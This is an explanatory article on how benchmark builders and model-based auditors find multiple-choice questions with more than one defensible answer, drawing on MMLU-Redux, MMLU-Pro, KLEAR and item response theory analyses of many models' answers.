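# Using AI models to find multiple-choice benchmark questions with more than one valid answer

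## How a multiple-choice question can have more than one valid answer

A multiple-choice benchmark is a fixed set of exam-style questions that researchers use to measure an AI system's knowledge and reasoning. The system, usually a large language model (a program that learns from text and replies in text), picks one of the listed answers to each question, and its score is the share of picks that match the benchmark's own answers. The best-known example is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which has about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. Other multiple-choice benchmarks test for dangerous knowledge, for instance about biological or chemical weapons. Some questions in these sets have two answers that an expert could defend, but the benchmark accepts only one, so a model that picks the other loses a point it should have earned. Checking thousands of questions by hand takes scarce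 experts a long time, so researchers have started using capable models to find the flawed ones.

### The parts of an item

An *item* consists of a *stem*, which is the text of the question, and *options*, which are the possible answers (four in MMLU). The benchmark counts one option, the *key*, as correct. The others are *distractors*, which their writer means to be wrong but tempting to someone who doesn't know the subject. An answer earns a point only if it matches the key.

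This scoring only makes sense if the key is a good answer and no distractor is. *KNIGHT* (2026), which describes a system for generating questions from a knowledge graph, breaks this assumption into three properties: the item has exactly one correct key, the evidence supplied with the item supports that key, and the options are not near-duplicates. Distractors are harder to get right than the key, because an author can write the key by knowing one true thing but must also be sure that no reasonable reading of the stem, rival convention or recent finding makes any distractor true. When two or more options are equally defensible but the benchmark accepts only one, the question is a *multi-answer item*.

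### How a second answer gets in

In the simplest case, two options are identical. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) reports an item in APTBench, a benchmark with questions on software engineering, where option A is marked correct and the identical option C is marked wrong. More often, the options are worded differently but mean the same thing. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, describe a formal logic item where (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C is marked correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C is marked incorrect, although the brackets don't change the meaning. In a school algebra item from Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, the task is to find the factors of 36 − 9x². Three of the four options multiply out correctly: (6 − 3x)(6 + 3x), (−3x + 6)(3x + 6) and 9(2 − x)(2 + x). Only the last is marked correct, presumably because it is the only one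 factored completely, but the question doesn't specify complete factoring.

One option can also include another. If a question asks what a whale is and offers both "a mammal" and "an animal", both answers are true, though "a mammal" is more informative. *MMLU-Pro+* (2024) creates this relation on purpose by adding options of the form "Both X and Y are correct" to existing items. When X and Y are both true, the combined option is the better answer, but X alone, the original key, is still true but incomplete. Whether an incomplete answer counts as wrong depends on instructions that the stem may not give.

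Other questions have more than one valid answer because the stem leaves out a condition. MMLU's professional law items are based on United States law but don't state this, and a lawyer trained elsewhere could reasonably defend a different option. One of its clinical items asks for the "second commonest" infection that patients catch in hospital, which has no single right answer unless the question specifies a place and a year. The keyed answer is ventilator-associated pneumonia. Truong and colleagues compared this with two published rankings. One puts surgical-site infections second, and the other has pneumonia and surgical-site infections tied for first.

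Unstated conventions can also make more than one answer valid, and they are harder to spot because people in a field stop noticing them. In abstract algebra, a ring is a set with addition and multiplication. Most modern textbooks also require it to contain an element that behaves like the number 1, but some authors do not. Gema and colleagues found MMLU items whose answer depends on the definition.

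Many items ask for the *best* answer, where "best" is a matter of degree. *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2024) describes an item in which Ash has redeemed themselves by retaking a test they failed, and the options are that Ash will feel relieved, accomplished or proud. Annotators who each saw only one option rated its plausibility from 1 to 5. "Proud" averaged 4.8, "relieved" 4.2 and "accomplished" 3.6, but the answer key does not say "proud". The top-rated option also differed from the key in 22.4% of the 250 items sampled from two commonsense benchmarks. When annotators saw all the options together and had to choose one, however, their majority agreed with the key in over 87% of cases. Comparing the options therefore settles some questions that separate ratings leave open, so the 22.4% should not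 be read as a count of broken items.

Experts also disagree about which option is "best". The medical professionals who reviewed MedQA, a set of medical board exam questions, found options so close that choosing between them required debating best practice. The disagreement can also be cultural. In one Thai exam question, a doctor is running to an emergency when the national anthem starts and everyone is expected to stand still. The answer marked correct is to run by a route where nobody will see. Running by the direct route is at least as defensible, and Truong and colleagues call it the morally better choice.

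Lastly, an item's correct answer can change over time. An item that asks for the world's most populous country and offers both China and India had one answer when its author wrote it and has another now. If the stem gives no date, a reader can defend either. If the newer answer isn't among the options, the item no longer has a correct one, as happened to an MMLU astronomy item after later discoveries. One MMLU item on informal carers avoids the problem by including "as of 2020" in the question.

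### Faults that look similar

Having more than one valid answer is easy to confuse with other problems. An item has a *wrong key* when the answer marked correct is not defensible. The key for one OpenbookQA item, for example, describes cold-blooded animals as "often hairless". Some questions can't be answered as written, such as one in MMLU's econometrics section that refers to "equation 16" without including it. In a grading error, the scoring program misreads the model's reply, though the item itself may be fine.

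Gema and colleagues built the taxonomy that much later work refers to. Fourteen experts re-annotated 5,700 MMLU items, 100 from each subject, and published the result as MMLU-Redux. The annotators first checked whether the stem was clear, and if it wasn't, they labeled the item 1a (*bad question clarity*). They then checked the options and used label 1b (*bad options clarity*) if any were unclear, similar or irrelevant. Finally, they looked for correct answers. They labeled an item 2a (*no correct answer*) if it had none, 2b (*multiple correct answers*) if it had several, and 2c (*wrong ground truth*) if it had exactly one but the benchmark's key gave a different answer.

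Because the checks run in sequence, 2b does not catch every multi-answer item. A law question with an unstated jurisdiction could go under 1a, and a question with two options that say the same thing could go under 1b. Truong and colleagues use three coarser categories: ambiguous questions, incorrect answer keys and grading issues. None is specifically for multiple answers, so the reviewers filed the factoring item under incorrect keys and the anthem item under ambiguous questions, although each has several good options, including the key.

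| Fault | Gema and colleagues | Truong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more options are defensible | Multiple correct answers (2b), sometimes 1a or 1b | Ambiguous question or incorrect answer key |
| The key is wrong and another option is right | Wrong ground truth (2c) | Incorrect answer key |
| No option is right | No correct answer (2a) | Usually incorrect answer key |
| The stem lacks something the reader needs | Bad question clarity (1a) | Usually ambiguous question |
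| The scoring program misreads a good reply | No category | Grading issue |

It can be hard to tell a bad stem from a bad set of options, since a vague stem is often the reason two options are both defensible. *KLEAR* (2026), a project on Korean-language benchmarks, assigns the fault to the stem if an option is undecidable only because the stem is ambiguous or incomplete. It assigns the fault to the answer set if the stem is clear but the reference material behind the item gives no criterion for choosing between two options. This rule is sensible, and it shows that any count of multi-answer items depends partly on how faults are classified.

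Grading errors are more common when the model has to write out an answer. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the scoring program accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". For multiple-choice questions, the program mostly has to find a letter in the reply. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) searches for the phrase "answer is" followed by a letter, tries a second pattern if that fails, and then assigns an option at random. A model can therefore still lose a point for unusual formatting. Better answer extraction fixes this problem, but it doesn't help when a question has two valid answers.

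### Why builders end up with such items

Many extra valid answers are introduced when a benchmark becomes too easy and researchers add options to make it harder. In early and mid 2024, most of the leading models scored between 86% and 87% on MMLU. Wang and colleagues responded with a harder version, for which OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo wrote six more options per item. Going from four options to ten cuts the success rate of blind guessing from 25% to 10%, but any of the six new options could accidentally be correct too. If each had a 2% chance of being defensible, independently of the rest, about 11% of items (1 − 0.98⁶) would gain at least one extra valid answer.

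The MMLU-Pro team had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro re-examine all the options for "false negatives", meaning correct options that the benchmark treated as wrong, and human experts then reviewed the candidates. The review recorded 2,266 false negatives and 844 incorrect answers. The team traced the false negatives mainly to the model-written distractors. Experts deleted each one they confirmed, and 17% of the finished items have fewer than ten options.

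Using models to write distractors is now ordinary practice, even in new benchmarks. *SuperGPQA* (2025), which covers 285 graduate disciplines, used one of four models, picked at random, to write a distractor, which an annotator then checked. The prompt called for a plausible but incorrect option and required that exactly one correct answer remain. These requirements are hard to meet together because the most plausible wrong answer is usually nearly right. The prompt alone can't guarantee that the new option is wrong, so the annotator needs to know the subject well enough to rule it out.

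Builders can also borrow options from other questions instead of generating them, but an option that was wrong for its original question can be a valid answer to the new one. *Turkish MMLU Pro* (Bayram, 2026) took 12,000 Turkish items with five options each and added five more to each from other items in the same section. A language model chose the additions and had to choose five even when all the candidates were weak. On 981 items that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered in both forms, its accuracy fell from 93.7% with five options to 83.1% with ten. It switched to a borrowed option in 102 of the 115 cases where it went from a correct answer to an incorrect one. These switches don't prove that the borrowed options were valid, because a good distractor would have the same effect and the order of the options also changed. Negative stems provide stronger evidence, since nearly any option borrowed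 from elsewhere is a defensible answer to a question like "Which of these is *not* a river?" Accuracy dropped by 24.4 points on stems that a simple rule classed as negative, compared with 5.9 on the others.

*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) encounters the same problem in a format where several questions share one pool of options. The original builders checked each question only against its own options, so the new format requires checking every question against the whole pool.

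Copying whole exam items into a benchmark can also remove context, leaving a question with two valid answers or none. MMLU, ARC and AQuA all draw on student exams, according to *BenchMarker* (2026). Students sitting an exam know which country's law they are studying, which chapter they have just read and what the instructions at the top of the page said, but the copied item often includes none of this. One MMLU "question" consists only of an argument that somebody called Timothy is spoiled and therefore inedible; the original instruction to pick the fallacy that best describes the reasoning is missing. Other items use abbreviations that were defined in an earlier exam question. Items with five options also had to be cut to four, sometimes by removing the correct one. Newer benchmarks inherit faults from the older ones they reuse, and Gema and colleagues report that errors from the original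 MMLU persist in MMLU-Pro.

### The effect on scores

Suppose that a share q of a benchmark's items have k defensible options each, the key among them, and that the remaining items are sound. Take a model that knows everything the benchmark tests. On a sound item it always picks the key. On a multi-answer item it can rule out all but the k defensible options, and nothing in the item reveals which of them the builder had in mind. If it picks evenly, it matches the key with probability 1/k. Its expected score is

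(1 − q) × 1 + q × (1/k) = 1 − q(1 − 1/k).

This comes to 97% with q = 6% and k = 2, and to 96% with k = 3. A perfect model would appear to have three or four points left to gain.

The ceiling is an average, so a model can score slightly above or below it by luck. If 60 items in a 1,000-item benchmark have two good answers, a perfect model matches the answer key on about 30 of those 60, with a standard deviation of nearly four. Two equally perfect models could easily score half a percentage point apart, which matters when the gaps between top-ranked models are that small.

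A wrong key lowers scores more than extra valid answers do. A competent model gets no credit on an item with a wrong key, so a share w of such items lowers the maximum score by w. Gema and colleagues estimate that 1.54% of MMLU items have multiple correct answers and 1.42% have a wrong key. If k = 2, the first group lowers a perfect model's score by about 0.8 points and the second by 1.4. Wang and colleagues name faulty items as one reason MMLU scores had stalled at around 87%. But if the MMLU-Redux estimate of 6.49% for errors of every kind is about right, faulty items can't have been the main reason, because a model that missed all of them could still score 93.5%.

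Models may not choose evenly among the valid answers. A model that has memorised the benchmark, or learned which phrasings exam writers prefer, will choose the keyed answer more than 1/k of the time. Gema and colleagues found that some models scored at least as well on faulty items as on sound ones in professional law and formal logic. They suggested memorisation as the cause, because a model should not otherwise be able to reach a faulty key. That reasoning works for wrong keys, but most of the faulty items in those two subjects (11 of 18 in law, 9 of 13 in logic) had multiple correct answers, so a model could reach the key without memorisation. An even choice between two correct options would still give only about 50%, so something else probably contributed to any higher scores.

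Extra valid answers don't raise the score expected from random guessing if the benchmark accepts only one option. A guesser who picks evenly among m options matches the key with probability 1/m, however many of the other options are also valid. The chance score would rise to k/m only if the benchmark accepted all k defensible options. *KNIGHT* states that violations of its three properties "inflate chance performance". This may be true of some violations, since a test taker who notices that two distractors are duplicates can discard both and guess among fewer options, but it isn't true of multi-answer questions scored against a single key.

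Suppose a model in between knows a share s of the material and guesses on the rest. Its expected score is s[1 − q(1 − 1/k)] + (1 − s)/m, which is s × q(1 − 1/k) lower than on a benchmark without such items. The loss is proportional to s. With q = 6% and k = 2, a model that knows half the material loses 1.5 points, and one that knows all of it loses 3.

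## Asking a model to judge every answer option

The most direct way to find multi-answer items is to give each item to a capable model and ask whether the item is sound. A model used this way is an *auditor*, and its report of a possible fault is a *flag*. The fault counts as confirmed only after a second review, called *adjudication*. The number of multi-answer items an auditor catches depends on the exact question in its prompt and on whether it has already seen the answer key.

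### Why checking the key is not enough

The obvious approach is to show the auditor the stem, the options and the key, and ask whether the key is right. This finds wrong keys but can't find multi-answer items, however good the auditor is, because the key in a multi-answer item is right. Suppose the question is "Which of these planets has rings?", the options are A) Mars, B) Saturn, C) Venus and D) Neptune, and the key is B. The auditor correctly confirms that Saturn has rings, so the item passes. Neptune also has rings, but the auditor doesn't have to check it to answer the prompt.

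A better approach is to hide the key, have the auditor answer the item, and compares its answer with the key. But if two answers are valid and the auditor is equally likely to pick either, it will match the key half the time, and the faulty item will pass. Repeating the question helps if the picks vary, since five independent attempts would all match the key only about 3% of the time. But attempts by one model are not independent. Most models would probably choose Saturn every time because its rings are famous, and five matching answers would then look like strong support for a faulty item. A mismatch is also hard to interpret, because the key may be wrong, the auditor may be wrong, or both options may be valid.

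A verdict on every option gets around this, because it no longer matters which of the good options the auditor prefers. The list of verdicts, set beside the key, also gives the type of fault:

| Options the auditor judges correct | Is the key among them? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| One | Yes | Sound item |
| One | No | Wrong key |
| Two or more | Yes | Multi-answer item |
| Two or more | No | Wrong key, with several valid answers |
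| None | No | No correct answer |

Judging every option produces more false alarms, because each distractor is another chance for a mistake. Suppose an auditor wrongly accepts each bad distractor 2% of the time, independently. It then flags about 6% of sound four-option items (1 − 0.98³) and about 17% of sound ten-option items (1 − 0.98⁹). If 1.5% of items have several valid answers, as Gema and colleagues estimate for MMLU, the auditor would raise about 58 false flags and at most 15 true ones per 1,000 four-option items. At that rate, a flag alone doesn't justify deleting or rewriting an item.

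### The audit, step by step

The auditor first works out its own answer from the stem and options, without the key. The main danger is *anchoring*, being pulled toward an answer it has already seen. An auditor that starts from the key can nearly always argue for it, especially when the stem asks for the "best" option.

A test by the *KLEAR* team gives some idea of how strong this pull could be. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote solutions to Korean exam questions with access to the answer key. For 150 of these, the team deleted every explicit statement of the final answer and gave the remaining reasoning, with the question and options, back to the same model. It chose the key on all 150, compared with 118 when it saw only the question and options. The reasoning may have supplied facts that the model lacked on the other 32, or it may just have been persuasive, whatever the key was. The test can't distinguish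 these explanations, and the team warns that it doesn't show the individual steps to be true, so reasoning written to fit a key is poor evidence that the key is sound.

For the planet item, the auditor's first record would be: "I take 'has rings' to mean 'has at least one known ring around it'. My answer is B." The auditor should write down how it interprets the stem and, if it finds two reasonable interpretations, answer under each. This reveals a stem that leaves out a condition before anyone looks at the options.

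Next, the auditor labels every option correct, incorrect or undecidable, and gives a reason for each. This guards against stopping at the first good answer. Exam questions normally have one right answer, so a model that has found one may reject the rest on weak grounds. The prompt should therefore state that any number of options may be defensible, including none or all of them. The reason for rejecting an option should identify a fault in that option, which "D is wrong because B is right" does not do. *KLEAR* similarly requires each distractor to result from one identifiable error, and 17.3% of its model-written drafts failed that criterion. A distractor without an identifiable error deserves a closer look, although it isn't necessarily a valid answer.

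The auditor should see all the options together while it judges each one, because comparing them settles some questions that separate ratings leave open, as it did for Palta and colleagues' annotators. When a question asks for the "best answer", an option should count as correct if no other option is clearly better, so two options tied for best are both correct.

The record for the planet item would look like this:

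| Option | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A) Mars | Undecidable | Astronomers have predicted a faint dust ring, but I don't know whether anyone has observed it |
| B) Saturn | Correct | It has a large ring system, visible through a small telescope |
| C) Venus | Incorrect | It has no known rings |
| D) Neptune | Correct | It has several faint rings, which Voyager 2 photographed in 1989 |

The "undecidable" verdict keeps the auditor from guessing. The reason should state whether the auditor lacks a fact, as with Mars, or the stem lacks a condition, because a search can fix only the first problem. For Mars, a search would show that astronomers have looked for the ring without detecting it, and the verdict would change to incorrect. Some auditors refuse to judge an item because of its subject. The record should list these refusals separately because they carry no information about the options.

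The auditor now sees the key for the first time. Before revealing it, the software should lock the earlier verdicts so that the auditor can add a correction but can't overwrite anything. Seeing the key sometimes reminds the auditor of a fact it had missed, and changing a verdict is then reasonable. If the auditor changes a verdict but can't cite a new fact, anchoring is the more likely explanation. For the planet item, the auditor writes, "The key is B, which I judged correct. I also judged D correct, and seeing the key gives me no reason to change that."

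The auditor then classifies the fault and proposes a repair. Multiple correct answers, a wrong key and a vague stem need different repairs, so it is of little use to tell the benchmark's maintainers only that an item is flawed. The record might read: "Options B and D are both correct, and the key is one of them. The stem is clear, so the fault lies in the options. Replacing Neptune with Mercury would fix the item, as would asking which planet has the most extensive rings."

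Finally, the flag goes to an adjudicator, ideally a subject expert or at least a model from a different developer. Anchoring is a risk again because the flag comes with an argument, so the adjudicator should answer the item before reading that argument, then check the evidence behind it. For the planet item, the last entry would be "Confirmed. Neptune's rings are well documented, and the stem does not exclude faint ones." If the auditor had flagged Mars because of the predicted ring, the adjudicator should have rejected the flag. It also makes sense to mix in some items that the auditor passed, because reviewing only flagged items can reveal false flags but not faults the auditor missed.

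### How published audits handle the key

Existing audits differ mainly in when the auditor sees the key and whether they ask about the other options. *KLEAR* checks the other options well. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 audits each new question against eleven criteria, three of which are relevant here: the key is correct, exactly one option is correct, and the stem has one reading and supplies everything the reader needs. The planet item would pass the first of these and fail the second. The auditor marks each criterion as pass, fail or uncertain and gives a rationale, and "uncertain" counts as a failure.

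Of 1,964 drafts, 1.2% failed on the correctness of the key, 1.9% on uniqueness and 1.1% on the stem. Lack of uniqueness was the most common of the three problems, and checking only whether the key is correct does not detect it.

*KLEAR* guards less well against anchoring. Its auditor receives the proposed key with the question and is instructed to solve the question independently before judging it. Leaving the key out of the prompt would be a stronger safeguard. The auditor doesn't receive the question writer's reasoning, which is a sensible precaution given the experiment above. However, the same model also writes the questions, so it may miss a second valid answer during the audit for the same reason it missed it when writing the question.

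The *KLEAR* results also show why revised items need a second audit. GPT-5.5 revised 1,662 drafts, often to fix other defects or to make the question harder for a weaker model. The team then audited all the revised drafts again and found that the revisions had fixed every uniqueness failure from the first audit, about 37 in all, but introduced 57 new ones.

Human annotators later found at least one defect in 49 of 301 questions that had passed all eleven criteria. This 16% doesn't measure how often the auditor missed multi-answer items, because none of the five human criteria covered whether a second option was correct. The most frequent complaint was readability. In the first stage, annotators were told not to verify the answer using their own subject knowledge. The closest criterion was whether the supplied knowledge and the facts of the case supported the key, and six questions failed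 it.

The automated stage also kept only questions that a weaker model, GPT-5-nano, answered incorrectly. This rule is meant to remove easy questions, but a model is also more likely to miss the key when another option is just as good. Any multi-answer questions that the auditor missed may therefore have been more likely than sound ones to pass this filter.

The audit of Turkish MMLU Pro comes closest to the order recommended above, at least in its instructions. Bayram recruited two reviewers, both native Turkish speakers with university degrees but without expertise in each subject, to check 200 of the 12,000 questions. They were instructed to first list every defensible answer among the ten options and comment on clarity and missing context, before seeing the key or learning which options came from other questions. In a second pass, they were to use that information to assess the key and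 each borrowed option.

In their final records, one reviewer listed several defensible answers for 47 questions, and the other listed several for 31 and left another 25 unresolved. These counts overstate the problem because the sample deliberately included many negative stems. After reweighting, they correspond to 18.8% and 14.9% of the benchmark. For 43 of the first reviewer's 47 questions and 15 of the second's 31, the defensible answers included both the key and a borrowed option, which is the fault one would expect borrowing to cause.

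The records are less reliable than the design. A script produced the second reviewer's second pass, and it marked all 1,000 borrowed options as valid distractors, including options that the same reviewer had earlier listed as answers. Later corrections settled 173 such options and removed 101 answer selections across 46 questions, which led to the 25 unresolved questions. Because the corrections drew on the first reviewer's answers, the two sets of records are no longer independent, and Bayram rightly reports no agreement statistic. He also could not establish whether the reviewers had used AI tools. According to the correction for one question, the reviewer deferred to the key, so the first pass may not have been blind throughout. Software that withheld the key until the first answers were final and logged the time of each entry would have prevented much of this doubt.

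*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* takes the opposite approach, showing models the correct answer from the start. The team gave each of three Google models the passage, one question, its correct answer and the options pooled from all the questions in its group, and asked for any other option that also answers the question. They flagged a question if at least two of the three models returned one.

Showing the answer key does less harm here than in a prompt that asks whether the key is right, because the models look specifically for other valid answers. But the prompt presents the key as correct, so it can't be used to find wrong keys, and a model that has just read "the correct answer" may be less likely to accept another.

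The screen flagged 113 of 1,500 questions (7.5%) from QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long passages. In 36 cases the rival was the correct answer to another question, and in 77 it was an option meant to be wrong. Each pool held 20 options, most of them written for other questions, so 7.5% is not an estimate for QuALITY's original four-option questions. The count may also be too low, because the program counted any reply it couldn't read as no flag.

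The two-of-three rule is a simple way to reduce false alarms. If each model flags 10% of sound questions and 70% of faulty ones, and their mistakes are independent, the rule flags 2.8% of sound questions and 78% of faulty ones. Models from one developer probably share many mistakes, so the real benefit is likely smaller.

After the team removed every group that contained a flagged question, the share of groups that Gemini 3.6 Flash answered entirely correctly rose from 52.0% to 56.2%. One would expect this rise if valid answers to the flagged questions had been marked wrong. However, Gemini 3.6 Flash was also one of the three screening models, so its votes helped decide which questions were flagged.

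The *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection Team, 2026) describes a similar check for short-answer questions used to train a model rather than benchmark one. These questions have no options, so the team first had to find rival answers. They had a model attempt each web-search question several times and collected the answers that came up more than once. A model then compared a rival answer with the key. The team dropped a question as underspecified if both answers satisfied it and as contradictory if neither did. They also dropped questions where the model chose the rival over the key.

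The check is easy to apply to multiple-choice items, where the distractors are the rival answers. Comparing the key only with distractors that a model picks would avoid many verdicts on ten-option items, but it would miss the planet item if every attempt chose Saturn, because Neptune would never be compared with the key. This shortcut is therefore better for deciding which items to audit first than for replacing the full set of verdicts.

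The Beam team diagnosed problems with its science questions in more detail. A model first rewrote each question so that only the reference answer was correct, for example by specifying the units or the sign convention. A model then solved the rewritten question several times, and a grader marked the attempts. A final review sorted the disagreements by cause. If several attempts gave the same answer and it differed from the reference, the reference was probably wrong. If a rejected attempt was defensible under another reading of the question, the question was ambiguous. If equivalent answers received different grades, the grader was at fault. The review attributed any remaining disagreements to the difficulty of the question.

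These distinctions are also useful for benchmark audits, but the Beam filters can be stricter. A developer who starts with over a million training tasks loses little by discarding some good ones, but discarding good questions from a benchmark changes what it measures.

### What search, code and files add

Many verdicts depend on facts that an auditor can check instead of recalling. A few lines of code would reveal the flaw in the school algebra item about factoring, and a truth table would do the same for the formal logic item with the extra brackets. A web search can find rival rankings of hospital infections. The benchmark's files may show that the original exam had an instruction at the top of the page that the copied item lacks.

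*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) introduces an auditor with these abilities, called Auto Benchmark Audit. One agent (a model that can take actions with software tools) downloads a benchmark's code, data and paper, and indexes the files that belong to each task. A second agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in the main runs, reads those files, runs commands and searches. For each problem it finds, it records a category, a severity, the supporting files, an explanation of the problem and its effect, and a suggested fix. The file references make adjudication much easier because a reviewer can open the evidence directly.

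The audit covered 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, many of them coding or tool-use tasks rather than multiple-choice questions. It found a major problem in 25.7% of tasks and only minor problems in another 15.1%. The share with major problems ranged from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety and alignment. Among multiple-choice benchmarks, major problems affected 5 of the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond and 142 of the 500 questions audited from SuperGPQA. Human reviewers checked 56 of the major findings. They fully confirmed 73%, and partial matches bring the total to 91%.

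These figures don't show what share of items have more than one valid answer. Auto Benchmark Audit sorts problems into instruction, environment and evaluation faults. An item with two valid answers could be classed as an instruction fault, because the stem is ambiguous, or as an evaluation fault, because the grading rejects one of the valid answers.

The severity scale can also miss such items. It rates an item by whether most of five experienced people in the field, if they saw only the task, would reliably produce something that the grader accepts. On the hospital infection item they would probably split, so the fault would count as serious. On the planet item most would choose Saturn because they could guess what the writer had in mind, and the item would look fine. The scale measures whether experts can predict the key, not whether the key is the only defensible answer, so an audit for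 multi-answer items also needs the verdict on every option.

Giving the auditor more evidence can change its findings considerably. On eight benchmarks, the team also ran a version in which the auditor read other models' recorded attempts and the resulting grades, and this version found major problems in more tasks. The version without recorded attempts had rated only 53% of those problems as major, on average. The tasks in this comparison mostly involve code and tools, where a recorded run exposes faults not visible in the task description. Recorded attempts could also help with multiple-choice items, since a model's explanation for picking Neptune may contain an argument the auditor missed.

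Tools make it harder to keep the answer key hidden, however. The files available to Auto Benchmark Audit include the reference answers, and a web search can lead to a page that reproduces the benchmark. The Beam team had the same problem when they trained their model to search the web. They blocked known sources of leaked answers and any page whose text closely matched both the question and its answer. An auditor could work under the same restrictions until its verdicts are final. It could use code and general search from the start, but the benchmark's own files only after the key is revealed.

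## Finding suspect questions from patterns in many models' answers

An auditor that judges every option has to read every question, which takes time and money on a benchmark with thousands of them. Maintainers often already have other evidence in the answers that dozens of models gave when researchers tested them. A *response matrix* records these results with a row for each model and a column for each question, using 1 if the model matched the answer key and 0 if it didn't. Strong models should match the key on a sound question more often than weak ones do. When they don't, the question may be faulty. A program can detect this pattern without the question's text, so developers could also screen questions they can't share.

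### Item response theory

Psychologists developed *item response theory* to analyse exams taken by people. From one table of right and wrong answers, it estimates both the ability of each test taker and the properties of each item. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use a version with four parameters per item:

P = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

P is the probability that a particular model matches the key of a particular item. The other symbols are:

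- θ (theta), the model's ability, on a scale where the models average 0 with a standard deviation of 1
- b, the item's difficulty, which is the ability at which the curve is halfway between its two extremes
- a, the item's discrimination, or how steep the curve is around that point
- c, the floor, which is the probability for a very weak model (about 0.25 if it guesses among four options, or less if a distractor attracts weak models)
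- d, the ceiling, which is the probability for an arbitrarily strong model
- σ, the logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1

On a sound question, d should be close to 1, because a strong enough model will nearly always answer correctly. If the key is wrong, strong models rarely choose the keyed answer, so d is close to 0 and the curve falls as ability rises.

Faulty items could distort the estimates of ability (θ), so Land and Bikel fit the model in two stages. They first estimate θ from 16,300 items on which stronger models clearly do better, assuming a ceiling of 1 and a floor at the guessing rate. They then hold θ fixed and fit a, b, c and d separately for each of 19,164 items.

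Ranking items by their ceiling d and reviewing the lowest works less well than one might expect. Over 12,000 items have a ceiling above 0.999 and 151 have one below 0.001, so d barely orders the items within either group. The fitting program can also return a poor solution. It gave one mislabelled item a ceiling of 0.73 even though strong models matched the label less often than weak ones.

Land and Bikel therefore fit each item twice more, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0. The first curve has to rise toward 1 and the second has to fall toward 0. Their score is the difference between the two fits:

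Δℓ = ℓ(d = 0) − ℓ(d = 1)

Here ℓ is the average log-likelihood per model, which measures how well the best curve of each type matches the recorded answers. A positive Δℓ means the falling curve fits better, so the item gets a flag.

### Results on seven benchmarks

The response matrix covered 114 models from 2023 to 2026 and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Four are *preference benchmarks*, which test whether a model can pick the better of several written responses. The other three are GPQA Diamond and multiple-choice versions of MATH and GSM8K, two sets of mathematics problems. The score flagged 874 items.

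To check the flags, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 compared the benchmark's label for each item with the most popular alternative. It then classed the label as correct, wrong or "subjective", which means that both answers are acceptable. Land and Bikel compared their score with several simpler rankings:

| How the items are ranked | Wrong labels in the top 100 | Wrong labels in the top 200 | Wrong or subjective labels in the top 874 |
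|---|---|---|---|
| Forced-ceiling score (Δℓ) | 98.0% | 95.0% | 81.0% |
| Misses among the ten best models | 89.0% | 91.5% | 78.6% |
| Low free ceiling (d) | 95.0% | 87.0% | 73.8% |
| Misses among all models | 80.0% | 73.5% | 66.2% |

Counting how many of the ten best models disagree with the answer key comes within 3.5 points of the new score in the top 200, and within 2.4 points over the longer list. Land and Bikel object that ten is an arbitrary number, but they agree that disagreement among strong models provides most of the signal. A maintainer who wants a first list of suspect questions could reasonably start with this count and skip the curve fitting.

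The 95% figure is weak evidence about multi-answer items, for two reasons. The first two columns leave out the items that GPT-5.4 called subjective, which is the category where an item with two good answers belongs. The flags also come overwhelmingly from preference benchmarks. GPQA, MATH and GSM8K supplied about 30% of the items but only 32 of the 874 flags.

### When strong models split between two valid answers

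Suppose a four-option question has two equally good answers, and the panel has four equal-sized groups of models with abilities of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The two weaker groups guess, so they match the answer key 25% of the time. The two stronger groups rule out both bad options and choose evenly between the good ones, so they match it 50% of the time.

If all four parameters are free, the best-fitting curve starts at 0.25 and levels off at a ceiling, d, of 0.5. Ranking items from lowest d to highest would put this one ahead of the thousands with ceilings near 1.

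The forced comparison has the opposite result. With d fixed at 1, the curve must eventually approach 1, but not necessarily within the panel's range of abilities. Setting a to 0.44, b to 1.2 and c to 0 gives match rates of 23%, 32%, 42% and 53% for the four groups, fairly close to the real ones. With d fixed at 0, the curve must eventually fall toward 0, but the fall can come beyond the strongest models in the panel. Since the real rates rise, its closest fit is flat at about 37.5% for all four groups. The average log-likelihoods are −0.6345 for the rising curve and −0.6616 for the falling one, so Δℓ is about −0.027 and the item is not flagged.

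In this example, Δℓ becomes positive only when the stronger groups match the key less than 25% of the time, the rate for groups that guess. The method can therefore find a multi-answer item if strong models agree on the valid answer that the benchmark marks wrong, but it misses the item if they split evenly or agree on the key. For the question about planets with rings, the key is Saturn, and strong models would probably all choose it, so the item would look sound. If the key were Neptune, the method would flag the item from the same answers. If every model chose Saturn, however, the item would not reach the fitting stage, because Land and Bikel first removed 1,685 items on which all the generative models gave the same answer.

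Some of the flagged questions have more than one valid answer. In one GSM8K question, the first paid hour of a carriage ride costs $15 and "each hour after that is twice the cost". The total is $75 if every later hour costs $30, and $105 if the price doubles each hour. Both totals are among the options. The answer key lists $75, but about 80% of models, including every frontier reasoning model, chose $105.

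Another flagged item asks for the most common way that a virus kills a cell. The original MMLU item had four options, and its key was programmed cell death. MMLU-Pro expanded it to ten options, and one of the new distractors, written by a model, described the cell bursting, which is about as well supported as the key. JudgeBench, one of the preference benchmarks, then turned the item into a choice between two written responses and kept the original key.

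The method also found duplicate options. Land and Bikel checked by hand every item outside GPQA that scored above 0.05. All sixteen from the multiple-choice version of MATH had two options that expressed the same answer in different notation. In one, the only difference was a space in the formula's formatting code. The method would not have flagged these questions if strong models had split evenly between the identical options, so the models must have favoured one, perhaps because they tend to pick the first correct option they see. It is unknown how many duplicates the method missed because the models split evenly.

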